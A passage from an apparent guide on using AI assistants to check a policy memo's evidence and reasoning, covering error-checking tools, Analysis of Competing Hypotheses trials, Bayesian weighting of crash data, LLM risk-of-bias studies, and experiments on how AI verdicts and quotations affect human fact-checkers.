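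Hit rates will probably be lower on a real memo. When Teo and colleagues moved from planted contradictions to papers whose authors had withdrawn them, their system's review matched the stated reason only 16% of the time, or 26% with looser matching. Part of the drop may come from vague withdrawal notes and from the subject, since most of those papers were in mathematics and physics. But about a third of the planted contradictions they examined didn't fit smoothly with the sentences around them, which could have made them easier to spot. The system also caught fewer contradictions the further they were from the main claims. A checker that reliably catches a mistake in the memo's first paragraph might easily miss one in an annex about how the police record crashes.

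Running several checkers catches more errors than running one. Litvak's best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and his worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. Omissions are hard to spot on an argument map too. Combining results also accumulates false flags. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems per run, with a 10% chance that one of them is a critical error. After ten runs, someone has to check about 100 items to find, on average, one critical error.

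### Checking one inference at a time

Most of those errors were wrong facts, figures or formulas. To find a weak inference, a checker has to assume the premises are true and ask whether the conclusion follows. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) presents a writing tool that does this. When the user finishes a draft essay and asks for an analysis, an LLM extracts the claims, premises and links, noting which premises work only together. It then takes each link separately, assumes the evidence is true, writes out its reasoning, and labels the link valid or invalid.

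The user sees the results either as visual feedback, which marks faulty passages in red and explains them, or through a chatbot. The chatbot asks about one link at a time without giving away the answer, and adds a reminder to the text only after the user has described the problem.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the links the tool extracted from 100 student essays had a 91.2% overlap with those human annotators marked. Its verdicts on validity were right 87% of the time, but they were tested on 100 pairs of short sentences from a general language dataset. Judging whether "A person is outdoors" follows from "A man is fishing in a lake" is much easier than judging whether a speed limit caused a fall in crashes, so the 87% isn't a measure of the tool's accuracy on essays or council memos.

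Seven people tried the tool, three with visual feedback and four with the chatbot. They were mostly positive, but one found the visual version complex, and another complained that the chatbot asked a question that the next sentences of the essay answered. Hugenroth and colleagues present this as a pilot, and it is too small to show whether either version improves reasoning.

An inference is strictly valid only if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Almost no step in a practical memo passes that test, so a checker that applied it would flag nearly every link. The assistant should instead describe a situation in which the premise is true and the conclusion false. For the step from the police count to the 40% claim, it could write, "Crashes fell to 30 because the bridge closure kept drivers away." The head of transport can then judge how likely that is. If the assistant can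 think of only far-fetched situations, the link is probably strong enough.

### How much work the flags create

Suppose the full map for the recommendation has 40 links and 4 of them are faulty. The assistant catches 75% of faulty links and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. On average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty links | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Sound links | About 4 | About 32 | 36 |

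More than half the flags are false, even though the assistant is right about 90% of the sound links. The flags still save time, because at three minutes a link, reading only the seven flagged ones takes about 20 minutes, while reading every link takes two hours.

But if the head of transport reads only those seven links, she can at most correct three faults and dismiss four false alarms. The fourth fault stays in the map, which now looks as if someone has checked it. About one in 33 of the unflagged links is faulty, down from one in ten before flagging, but this is reassuring only if the missed fault is unimportant. If the assistant's misses are independent, it will catch all four faults less than a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), so she should expect it to have missed at least one. The absence of flags can also make her less careful about the remaining links, which is a form of over-reliance.

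If a second assistant had the same hit and false-alarm rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, the two together would catch 94% of faulty links and wrongly flag about seven sound ones. In practice, checkers tend to miss some of the same faults, so the two would catch fewer.

She should therefore use the flags to decide what to read first, but also read the links the recommendation depends on most, even if the assistant hasn't flagged them. In the memo, these are the steps from the police count to the claim about the limit and from the centre to residential streets.

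### The conflicts in the memo's file

The two traffic pages contradict each other on any ordinary reading. If both describe the same streets in the same year, total traffic could have stayed the same only if other traffic grew by as much as through traffic fell, and neither page mentions such growth. The assistant should show the two passages side by side, and an officer should then find out where, when and how each figure was measured. Until then, the head of transport shouldn't use the unchanged volume to dismiss the bridge closure, or the closure to dismiss the limit.

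Crashes recorded by the police fell from 50 to 30, while the number of people the hospital treated fell from 42 to 40. That is 0.84 people treated per recorded crash in the first year and 1.33 in the second. Both counts could be accurate. Each crash may have hurt more people in the second year, or the police may have recorded a smaller share of crashes. The hospital may also have treated people from crashes the police never heard about.

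If the assistant labels this a contradiction, the head of transport may think she has to throw out one of the counts. The assistant would do better to write beside each figure what it counts, where, over what period and who collected it, and to ask why the two moved so differently. One possible answer is that the police recorded a smaller share of crashes, which would undermine the 40% claim even if every number in the file is correct.

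## Weighing evidence for rival explanations

The head of transport now knows which pages in the file conflict, but not how much weight to give each one. The fall in the police count has at least three possible explanations: the limit worked, something else such as lighter traffic made the streets safer, or the police recorded a smaller share of crashes. To choose between them, she has to judge how reliable each item's source is, how diagnostic the item is, and whether it is independent of the other items, because an item can do well on two of these and still deserve almost no weight.

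### What gives an item its weight

Reliability is about whether to believe the item at all. Under NATO's intelligence doctrine, analysts rate the source and the claim separately, because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour. The source gets a letter from A ("completely reliable") to E ("unreliable"), and the claim gets a number from 1 ("completely credible") to 5 ("improbable"). Analysts use F or 6 when they can't judge.

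People don't read these ratings as their wording suggests. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates how likely a claim with each rating was to be accurate. The average answer was 83% for a claim rated A1 and 44% for one rated F3, which means that the source's reliability can't be judged and the claim is "possibly true". So on average, people treated not knowing a source's reliability as mild evidence against its claim. Misjudging a source can also do serious harm. An informant code-named Curveball invented claims about Iraqi biological weapons, which became a significant part of the case for the 2003 invasion.

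Diagnostic evidence is much more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. All three explanations would lead us to expect a lower police count, so the count does little to separate them, even if it is perfectly reliable. The hospital figures are more useful because an almost steady number of patients is more likely if the police recorded a smaller share of crashes than if injury crashes really fell by 40%.

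Two items of evidence are independent if, once you know which explanation is true, learning one of them tells you nothing more about the other. The newspaper report is not at all independent of the police count. It repeats that count, so it leaves out any crashes the police missed. The hospital figures are partly independent of the police count. Both depend on the same crashes, but doctors don't use police records to decide whom to treat.

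### Scoring explanations in a table

The best-known method for making these judgements is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer developed it at the CIA because he thought analysts settle on a favourite explanation too early and then look for support. The analyst lists explanations that exclude each other and together cover every possibility, then draws a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence. She works along one row at a time, marking how consistent that item is with each explanation.

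Next, she removes items that fit every explanation equally well and, in each column, adds up only the marks against that explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it leads, even if another has more evidence for it. Finally, she checks whether the result depends on one or two items and notes what future evidence would change it.

For the memo, the question might be what the main reason was for the fall in the police count. Here a mark of −1 means inconsistent, and 0 means consistent or neutral:

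| Evidence | The limit | Another cause, such as less traffic | Less complete police records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police count fell from 50 to 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newspaper reported the police count | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison district fell from 48 to 36 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| People treated in hospital fell only from 42 to 40 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Traffic volume did not change | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bridge closure removed a fifth of through traffic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
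| Total | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Crashes in the comparison district fell by a quarter without a limit, which weakens the case that the limit caused the drop in the centre. If the centre had followed the same trend, 12 or 13 of the 20 crashes in that drop would have been avoided anyway.

The explanation that police records became less complete ranks well ahead, but mainly because nobody has looked for evidence against it. The file has no page on how the police record crashes. The bridge closure is the best evidence that traffic fell, but it doesn't improve that explanation's score because the rule ignores supporting evidence. If the analyst followed the instructions, she would even delete the row for the bridge closure.

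Heuer took the rule from the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. That idea works for "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes, but not for "less traffic was the main reason", because each page in the file can only make that somewhat more or less likely.

The marks are also coarse, so two analysts who agree about the evidence can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose both think that five items count weakly against the limit and three count somewhat more strongly against less traffic. One analyst gives each of the three stronger items −2 and each of the others −1. The limit then totals −5 and less traffic −6, so the limit is ahead. The other analyst reserves −2 for evidence that nearly refutes an explanation and gives every item −1. Less traffic then totals −3 and the limit −5, so less traffic is ahead.

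Software versions of ACH do take reliability into account. In the version that Karvetski and Mandel tested, an "inconsistent" mark takes 2 points off an explanation if the analyst rates the item high for both reliability and relevance, but only half a point if she rates it low for both. There is no such adjustment for independence. If the newspaper had also printed the comparison district's figures, the limit would lose a second point for the same crashes. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which ACH users made this mistake, rating two perfectly correlated facts as if they were separate evidence. They did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see.

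### What the trials of ACH found

Intelligence agencies in several countries teach ACH, though they adopted it with very little testing. None of the trials so far involved AI, but they are relevant because an AI assistant can fill in an ACH table in seconds, and many people will be tempted to ask for one.

The first good trial randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to two groups. One group had just been trained in ACH and had to use it, while the other worked as they liked without the training. All of them estimated the chance that a stranger belonged to each of four tribes, given the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it, such as speaking a certain language. The researchers could calculate the right answers from these figures, provided the characteristics were independent within each tribe.

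The ACH group's estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average, and the other group's by 21. Picking numbers at random would have given an error of 33 points. The trial found no gain in accuracy from ACH, but it didn't establish a loss either, because the gap between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. This difference could also be due to chance, although the wrong total accounted for significantly more of the error in the ACH group (73%) than in the group without ACH (50%). The evidence that ACH makes judgements less consistent is therefore only suggestive.

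The ACH group was much better at telling which characteristics were informative. Its usefulness ratings correlated 0.68 with the true values, compared with 0.17 for the other group. But analysts in the ACH group who rated the evidence well were no more accurate than those who rated it badly. A plausible reading is that going along the rows helps people see which evidence is diagnostic, but adding up the marks against each explanation then discards this information.

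Two simple corrections did help. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, and most of that gain came from the first three people. Part of the gain from averaging is an artefact, because averaging random numbers reduced the error about as much. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not.

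Later trials tried to make the task more realistic. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case with one main suspect. Some learned about ACH and the others received general information about bias. Each could ask six questions from a list of 24, half of which would bring out incriminating facts and half exonerating ones. ACH should have reduced any tendency to look for confirmation of the suspect's guilt, but both groups preferred the exonerating questions, so there was no such bias to correct. The students who learned about ACH also failed to apply it properly, and only about a third of them said they used the table.

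In Karvetski and Mandel's trial, participants judged whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist, using evidence of mixed quality from a background check and two informants with different ratings. The researchers tested whether each person's judgements were consistent with one another, because there was no right answer against which to measure accuracy. Participants had already stated how far they trusted each kind of source, so the researchers could work out what each person ought to have concluded.

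ACH made no significant difference on any of these tests. Across both groups, only 65% of people's answers favoured the identity that their own earlier figures made more likely. When the researchers reversed the evidence in a case, answers that should have mirrored each other were off by 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it (p = 0.051). Both groups were also far too cautious. Their own figures implied conclusions that were on average 33 points from an even chance, but their answers moved only 13 points from it.

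When participants in the ACH group considered a piece of evidence no better than a coin toss, it still moved their marks in the table about a third as far as evidence they considered certain. The estimate is rough, because participants' trust in the evidence explained only about 5% of the variation in their marks. Still, it suggests that people fill in a cell because the table has one, even when they doubt the evidence.

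A further experiment tested only the layout. Researchers gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same evidence as text, as an ACH table with the explanations in columns, or as a table with the explanations in rows. They designed one task so that anyone who counted only supporting evidence would choose the wrong explanation. Most people given the text or the ACH table chose that explanation, but most people given the table with explanations in rows did not. This may be because reading along a row keeps all the evidence about one explanation together. The layout did not affect how people responded to changes in the credibility of the evidence.

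The same researchers then gave ACH tables to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About two thirds weighed the evidence for and against each explanation, and only a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone. The nine who counted only evidence against, as ACH requires, did worst at adjusting to a change in credibility, though that is a very small group. ACH may correct for a bias that many analysts don't have.

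### What can be said for ACH

ACH is supposed to rank explanations, but most of the tests in these trials asked for exact probabilities, which its defenders can call the wrong standard. The trial with 50 analysts also tested ranking, and ACH made no real difference there. The average correlation between the analysts' order and the right one was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it.

A better reply is that the trials left out the parts of the work where ACH might help most. Every participant received a ready-made list of explanations. In an actual investigation, someone has to think of them, and a blank column is a reminder that there may be another. Participants also worked alone, whereas Heuer recommended the table for groups because it shows colleagues exactly which cell they disagree about. Nobody tested whether a completed table helps a supervisor find a mistake six months later. Critics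 answer that if ACH doesn't help with tidy problems, there is no obvious reason to expect it to help with messy ones. That is a fair point about scoring, but it doesn't apply to thinking of explanations or settling disagreements, because the tidy problems didn't involve either.

On this evidence, the head of transport should keep the table but ignore the totals. Filling in the rows made the British analysts better at spotting diagnostic evidence, and she can use a column with no marks against it, like the one for police records, to decide where to look next. To combine the evidence, she needs a method that counts support as well as conflict and accounts for overlap between sources.

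### Putting numbers on the weights

Bayes' rule is the standard method. In its odds form, it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures exactly how diagnostic the evidence is. It is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't help to choose between the two, and a ratio of 10 multiplies the odds of the first explanation against its rival by ten.

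Karvetski and Mandel give an example that also shows how a source's reliability affects the odds. Suppose a background check makes it 75% likely that a suspect is a street artist, which is odds of 3 to 1. An informant who is right 55% of the time agrees. The likelihood ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or 1.22, so the odds rise to 3.67 to 1. A second informant, who is right 95% of the time, says that the suspect is a gang member. This ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053, so the odds fall to 0.19 to 1, which is a 16% chance that the suspect is a street artist. The second informant's report outweighs the background check and the first informant's report combined. Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only because the sources are independent.

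We can apply the same steps to the memo. We compare the officer's claim that the limit cut crashes by 40% with the claim that the limit had no effect. We start with the police count alone and assume for now that nothing else changed.

1. The count fell to 30 ÷ 50 = 0.60 of what it was. It is easier to work with the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is −0.511, because its random variation roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve.
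2. If crashes happen independently of each other, the standard error of the logarithm, which is the typical size of its random variation, is √(1/50 + 1/30) = 0.231.
3. If the limit cut crashes by 40%, the expected value is ln 0.60 = −0.511, exactly what the police found. If it had no effect, the expected value is ln 1 = 0, which is 0.511 ÷ 0.231 = 2.21 standard errors away.
4. The height of a normal curve at a distance of z standard errors from its centre is proportional to e^(−z²/2). The likelihood ratio is therefore e^(2.21²/2), or about 11.5.

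So the police count alone favours a 40% cut over no effect by about 11.5 to 1. If the head of transport had thought the two equally likely, she would now be 92% sure of the 40% cut. (An exact calculation, without the normal curve, gives about 12.5 to 1, so the approximation does little harm.)

Now suppose that an assistant treats the newspaper report as a second, independent item. Because the report gives the same figures, the assistant gives it the same likelihood ratio, and 11.5 × 11.5 is about 133 to 1. The head of transport would then be more than 99% sure. But the newspaper copied its figures from the police count, so once she has that count, the report's likelihood ratio should be 1.

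The comparison district has the opposite effect. Crashes there fell to 36 ÷ 48 = 0.75 of the earlier figure without any limit. If the centre would have followed the same trend, the question is how much further it fell:

1. The ratio of the two changes is 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80, so crashes in the centre fell 20% more than the trend. The logarithm is −0.223.
2. All four counts vary by chance, so the standard error grows to √(1/50 + 1/30 + 1/48 + 1/36) = 0.319.
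3. The 95% interval for the logarithm is −0.223 ± 1.96 × 0.319, which converts back to a rate ratio between 0.43 and 1.50. The data are compatible with anything from a 57% cut to a 50% rise.
4. The observed value is (0.511 − 0.223) ÷ 0.319 = 0.90 standard errors from a 40% cut and 0.223 ÷ 0.319 = 0.70 from no effect. The likelihood ratio is e^((0.70² − 0.90²)/2), or about 0.85.

Odds of 0.85 to 1 mean that the evidence very slightly favours no effect over the 40% cut. Someone who began with even odds would now give the 40% cut a 46% chance. The odds are close to even because 0.80 is almost halfway between 0.60 and 1 on a logarithmic scale.

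The arithmetic was correct every time. The answer moved from 133 to 1 down to 0.85 to 1 because of two decisions about structure, namely whether the newspaper is separate evidence and whether the comparison district shows what would have happened anyway. Other decisions matter too:

| Calculation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 40% cut against no effect, police count alone | 11.5 to 1 |
| The same, with the newspaper as independent evidence | 133 to 1 |
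| 40% cut against no effect, adjusted for the comparison district | 0.85 to 1 |
| The same, if the bridge closure alone would have cut crashes in the centre by a further 10% | 0.50 to 1 |
| 20% cut against no effect, adjusted for the comparison district | 1.28 to 1 |
| 40% cut against no effect, hospital figures alone | 0.12 to 1 |

Readers can easily overlook how the explanations were chosen. The officer's 40% comes from the police count, so it fits that count perfectly, and 11.5 to 1 is the highest ratio any effect size could get from those figures. With the comparison district included, a 20% cut fits best. Bayes' rule compares only the explanations it is given, and here both of the original two may be false.

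The last row comes from putting the hospital figures through the same four steps. On their own they favour no effect by nearly 9 to 1, but that assumes the number of people treated should fall in proportion to the number of crashes. Patient numbers also vary more than the formula allows, because one bad crash can send four people to hospital. She shouldn't multiply this ratio by the one for the police count, because both depend on the same crashes.

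Crash counts can also vary more than the formula allows, for example when one icy week causes several crashes. If the true variance were twice as large, the police count alone would favour the 40% cut by only 3.4 to 1. And if the city chose the centre for its first 30 km/h limit because the centre had just had an unusually bad year, some of the fall in crashes would have happened anyway.

An assistant is useful here because it can quickly rerun the calculation for every combination of assumptions. It should give the head of transport the table of results instead of a single number. She, or a statistician she trusts, still has to decide which rows are reasonable. Even if the assistant's arithmetic is correct, it can count the newspaper twice if nobody tells it where the journalist got the figures.

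### What LLMs do with evidence

Medical researchers have the most experience of asking LLMs to judge the quality of evidence. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question and appraises each one, including its risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or conduct have distorted the result. For a randomised trial, a reviewer might ask whether doctors could have guessed which treatment the next patient would get. In 2019, Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, released RoB 2, a revised tool for judging risk of bias.

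LLMs' accuracy depends on how much interpretation a judgement requires. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (2026) summarises earlier research in which LLMs were more than 85% accurate on a simpler checklist that relies on finding explicit statements in the text. In another study, accuracy was as low as 57% for some parts of RoB 2, which requires more interpretation. In the memo's file, an assistant can probably find out whether a page names the streets where someone counted the traffic, but it is harder to judge whether those streets are the right ones.

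Methods other than randomised trials can require even more interpretation. *Large Language Models for Full-Text Methods Assessment* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses mediation analysis as its test case. Researchers use mediation analysis to study how a cause produces its effect, for instance whether a speed limit prevents crashes by slowing drivers down or by sending them along other roads. A study can use all the right terms and still leave out a factor that affects both speed and crashes, so a reviewer has to consider what the study omits as well as what it reports.

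These accuracy figures need some caution because the human judgements used as the answer key are themselves inconsistent. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (2025) cites estimates of agreement between human reviewers that range from 16% to 81%. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025), three experienced reviewers assessed 46 trials separately and then settled their differences, but their agreed judgements still differed significantly from those in the published Cochrane reviews of the same trials. An LLM that perfectly matched one set of judgements would therefore have been marked wrong on some of those in the other.

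The research also moves more slowly than the models, so the published figures describe models that are at least a generation old. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 between March and May 2025, and came out in March 2026. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) tested LLMs on 29 trials. The study ended in February 2025 and was published in September 2026.

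Better AI models won't remove the need for a human check as long as experts disagree this much, because the experts disagree partly about what the right answer is. The three reviewers' procedure is a sensible one to follow. The assistant and the officer could each rate the sources in the file without seeing the other's ratings, then discuss the sources they rated differently.

LLMs can also suggest the explanations themselves, a step the ACH trials left out. Early results were poor. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on sets of reports from intelligence training exercises, each with a hidden plot. The models mostly summarised the reports and missed what connected them.

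Newer models do much better on a related task. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 988 research papers, company filings, accident reports and accounts of computer failures to remove the conclusions. They then asked 15 LLMs to suggest hypotheses worth investigating. Another LLM compared the answers in pairs, and its overall ranking of the models closely matched that of human experts, though the match was much weaker in biomedicine. Hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above those the researchers had extracted from the original documents.

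Zhong and colleagues also let the LLMs choose from a set of 12 structured techniques, including ACH. The results were mixed, as they were for people. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 rating points, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60, on a scale where the best and worst models started about 360 points apart. But weak models didn't generally gain more than strong ones. The techniques sometimes did harm by leading a model to narrow its list of candidates too much. Since the models picked their own combinations of techniques, the effect of ACH alone is unknown, but there is no reason to assume that an assistant's analysis is better because it comes in an ACH table.

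For the memo, the head of transport could ask an assistant to list every explanation it can generate for the fall in the police count, before anyone scores them, because adding a column takes very little work.

### Deciding when to commit

She may still have two or three explanations that fit the evidence about equally well. *Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) proposes a rule for what people and AI systems should do then. (Abduction is reasoning from an observation to what would explain it.) An LLM suggests combinations of causes, experts estimate whether the causes strengthen or weaken each other, and the people responsible for the decision set a threshold that an explanation must reach before anyone commits to it. They should set it higher when a wrong explanation would do more harm.

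Each combination of causes gets a score:

score = fit × (1 + η × coherence) ÷ (1 + η)

Fit is a weighted average, from 0 to 1, of how well each cause matches what people observed. Coherence runs from −1, if the causes work against each other, to 1, if they reinforce each other. The constant η, between 0 and 1, sets how much coherence matters.

A group should commit to an explanation only if it reaches the threshold and beats every plausible rival that is incompatible with it by a margin, which grows with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and the margin is 0.15. An explanation that scores 0.74 reaches the threshold, but if an incompatible rival scores 0.68, the group should commit to neither. The system then reports which explanations are still possible, how they compete, and what evidence would decide between them. Pareschi calls this a suspended decomposition and argues that it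 stops a group from following whichever person or AI system first sounds confident.

His main example is an outbreak of a respiratory illness among people of working age in two neighbouring cities. Three explanations fit, and all include infection at work and at home. One adds crowded commuter transport, another adds poor ventilation, and the third adds groups of workers who don't follow precautions. Officials who saw all three could act on the shared causes while they looked for evidence to tell the explanations apart, instead of spending the whole budget on ventilation because that explanation came up first.

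This is an untested proposal with worked examples, and the scoring needs work. Fit depends on a language model's measure of how similar the descriptions of a cause and an observation are in meaning, not on how likely the cause is to have produced the observation. A page about a bridge closure and a page about traffic would probably score as similar even if the closure had not affected traffic.

The formula also treats independent causes oddly. Pareschi states that the score equals the fit when the causes don't affect each other, but coherence is then 0, and the formula as printed gives the fit divided by 1 + η. With η at 1, a set of independent causes would get half the score of a set with the same fit whose causes reinforce each other. An explanation with only one cause, such as the limit alone, has no pairs of causes from which to calculate coherence.

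The head of transport could apply a threshold without this formula, using the odds from Bayes' rule. She would be wise to write the threshold down before she sees the odds. If she had decided to accept the officer's 40% claim only at odds of 10 to 1 or better, she would have accepted it on the police count alone, but the adjusted odds of 0.85 to 1 would be far below her threshold.

But she may not need to settle the cause to make a recommendation. Suppose for simplicity that the limit either works as well on residential streets as the officer claims or does nothing, and that she puts the chance that it works at 46%. If failing to extend a limit that works would be three times as bad as extending one that doesn't, she should extend it whenever that chance is above 25%. If extending a useless limit would be three times as bad, she should wait until the chance is above 75%. The same evidence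 therefore supports extending the limit in the first case and waiting in the second. Either way, she can't tell the council that the limit cut crashes by 40%.

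## Showing the AI's work to the person who decides

The head of transport still has to read what the assistant has produced, and the way it appears on her screen can change what she concludes. Suppose she wants to know whether the bridge closure reduced traffic in the centre. The assistant could show her:

- the relevant sentences from the two traffic pages, and nothing else
- those sentences with its reasoning about them
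- a verdict, such as "Traffic probably fell"
- a confidence figure beside the verdict, such as 70%.

The AI could also set out its reasoning in paragraphs or as a map. Commercial search tools increasingly give an answer, an explanation and some links together. This is convenient but may not be the best way to help the person deciding notice when the answer is wrong.

### How a verdict can help or harm

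Seeing an AI's verdict makes the reader more likely to agree with it, whether or not it is right, so it can correct a mistake or cause one. Adding reasons can strengthen this effect for both right and wrong answers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested AI advice on tutoring decisions, written reasoning made people more willing to accept the AI's correct suggestions but less likely to reject its incorrect ones.

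Sources seem to affect people's reliance on AI differently from explanations. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared LLM answers. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so an assistant that removes inconsistencies from its explanations may also be removing a useful warning.

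It isn't clear how many of these people read the sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, point out that participants clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time, so the good reputation of the linked websites may explain much of the result. In their own experiment, 208 people each judged eight claims that an AI had already fact-checked. Participants could open the documents behind the AI's verdict with one click in the same window, but couldn't see where the documents came from. They overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful thing on the screen, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they also had an explanation. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak.

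These are people's own reports of what helped, and they may be mistaken. The setting also matters. In a pilot without a time limit, people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. Warren and colleagues then limited people to five minutes per claim and asked them whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, instead of whether the claim was true.

Explanations are most useful when they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with a total of 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The head of transport can usually check a quotation easily if it comes with a page number, but would probably have to redo most of the work to check an explanation of why the comparison district resembles the centre.

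### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared most of these displays on one task. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The team's AI checker, built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

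The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict, and it was a fairly good guide to how often the AI was right. People recruited online also rated the sentences, and could do their own web research.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
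|---|---|
| One person, without help | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people, without help | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with a majority vote on its low-confidence cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with the AI's search results and quotations shown to the voters | 91.3% |

(An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.)

To combine the two, Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the people's vote for the other 280 sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of those 280 and the vote on 71.3%, so using the vote gave about 30 more correct verdicts. This worked because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's as the AI became less confident. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they measured the result on, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

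A city could divide up the boxes on its map like this, which nobody can do with a single memo. The assistant could compare each box with its source passage many times, and an officer could read the boxes on which the runs disagreed. Before relying on this, the officer should check a sample of the boxes on which every run agreed, because the runs will also agree if the assistant makes the same mistake every time.

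Jain and colleagues also tested nine displays, each with a separate group of about 72 people, and had another group work without help. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 280 low-confidence sentences with each of the main displays. "No clear change" means no statistically significant difference from the group without help.

| What people saw | All 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
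|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| All of these and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Lower |
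| Two opposing cases | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict together raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on about 60% of these sentences, so those losses cancelled most of the gain. Search results and quotations helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest this may be because an AI can find the right passage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, while someone who sees only the passage can draw a better one.

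The display with reasoning and verdicts would start to work better than quotations once the AI was right about three quarters of the time, assuming people followed its verdicts just as often on easier sentences. But at about that accuracy, the AI alone would do as well as a person reading its verdicts, so there would be little reason to ask the person.

For the display with opposing cases, the AI wrote one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't, with no replies. People didn't over-rely on the AI with this display, but they were no more accurate than without help. They had twice as much to read as with any other display and may have ignored it. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, so this was a weak version of debate.

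The researchers offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Even with this bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

The harm from verdicts with reasoning is better established than the benefit of quotations. The harm was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), and it also appeared in the groups with a bonus. The overall benefit of quotations was less certain (p = 0.023). With nine displays, there was roughly a one in five chance that at least one would differ that much from no help even if none had any effect.

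### What changed with practice

The researchers later returned to the same pool of people, who had done more fact-checking by then. Individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, which included confidence, now lowered accuracy overall, to 70.0% from 74.1% without help (p = 0.004).

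This makes sense if practised raters can find the evidence themselves. Deferring to the AI is also more likely to make them less accurate, because someone who is right 74% of the time will usually do worse by following an AI that is right 60% of the time. But people chose whether to come back and practise, so some of the improvement could be because weaker raters had dropped out.

Practice may also explain part of the 91.3%. The voters who saw quotations included people from earlier rounds, while the 89.3% came from the first round. In the last round, practised voters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, and quotations raised it only to 90.5%. Someone deciding alone should expect lower accuracy than 91.3% or 89.3%, since both figures rely on votes. With one person judging each sentence instead of a vote, the 91.3% would have been just under 90%.

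### Text or map

*Graphionale* tested whether people judge an AI's reasoning better as a map or as text. GPT-5.4 wrote an argument map for each problem, and the program showed it either as a diagram or as text with headings and bullet points, so the content was the same. Each box in the diagram had a short label, and the full sentence appeared when the reader pointed at the box. Unlike the early prototype, the diagram could show objections as well as support.

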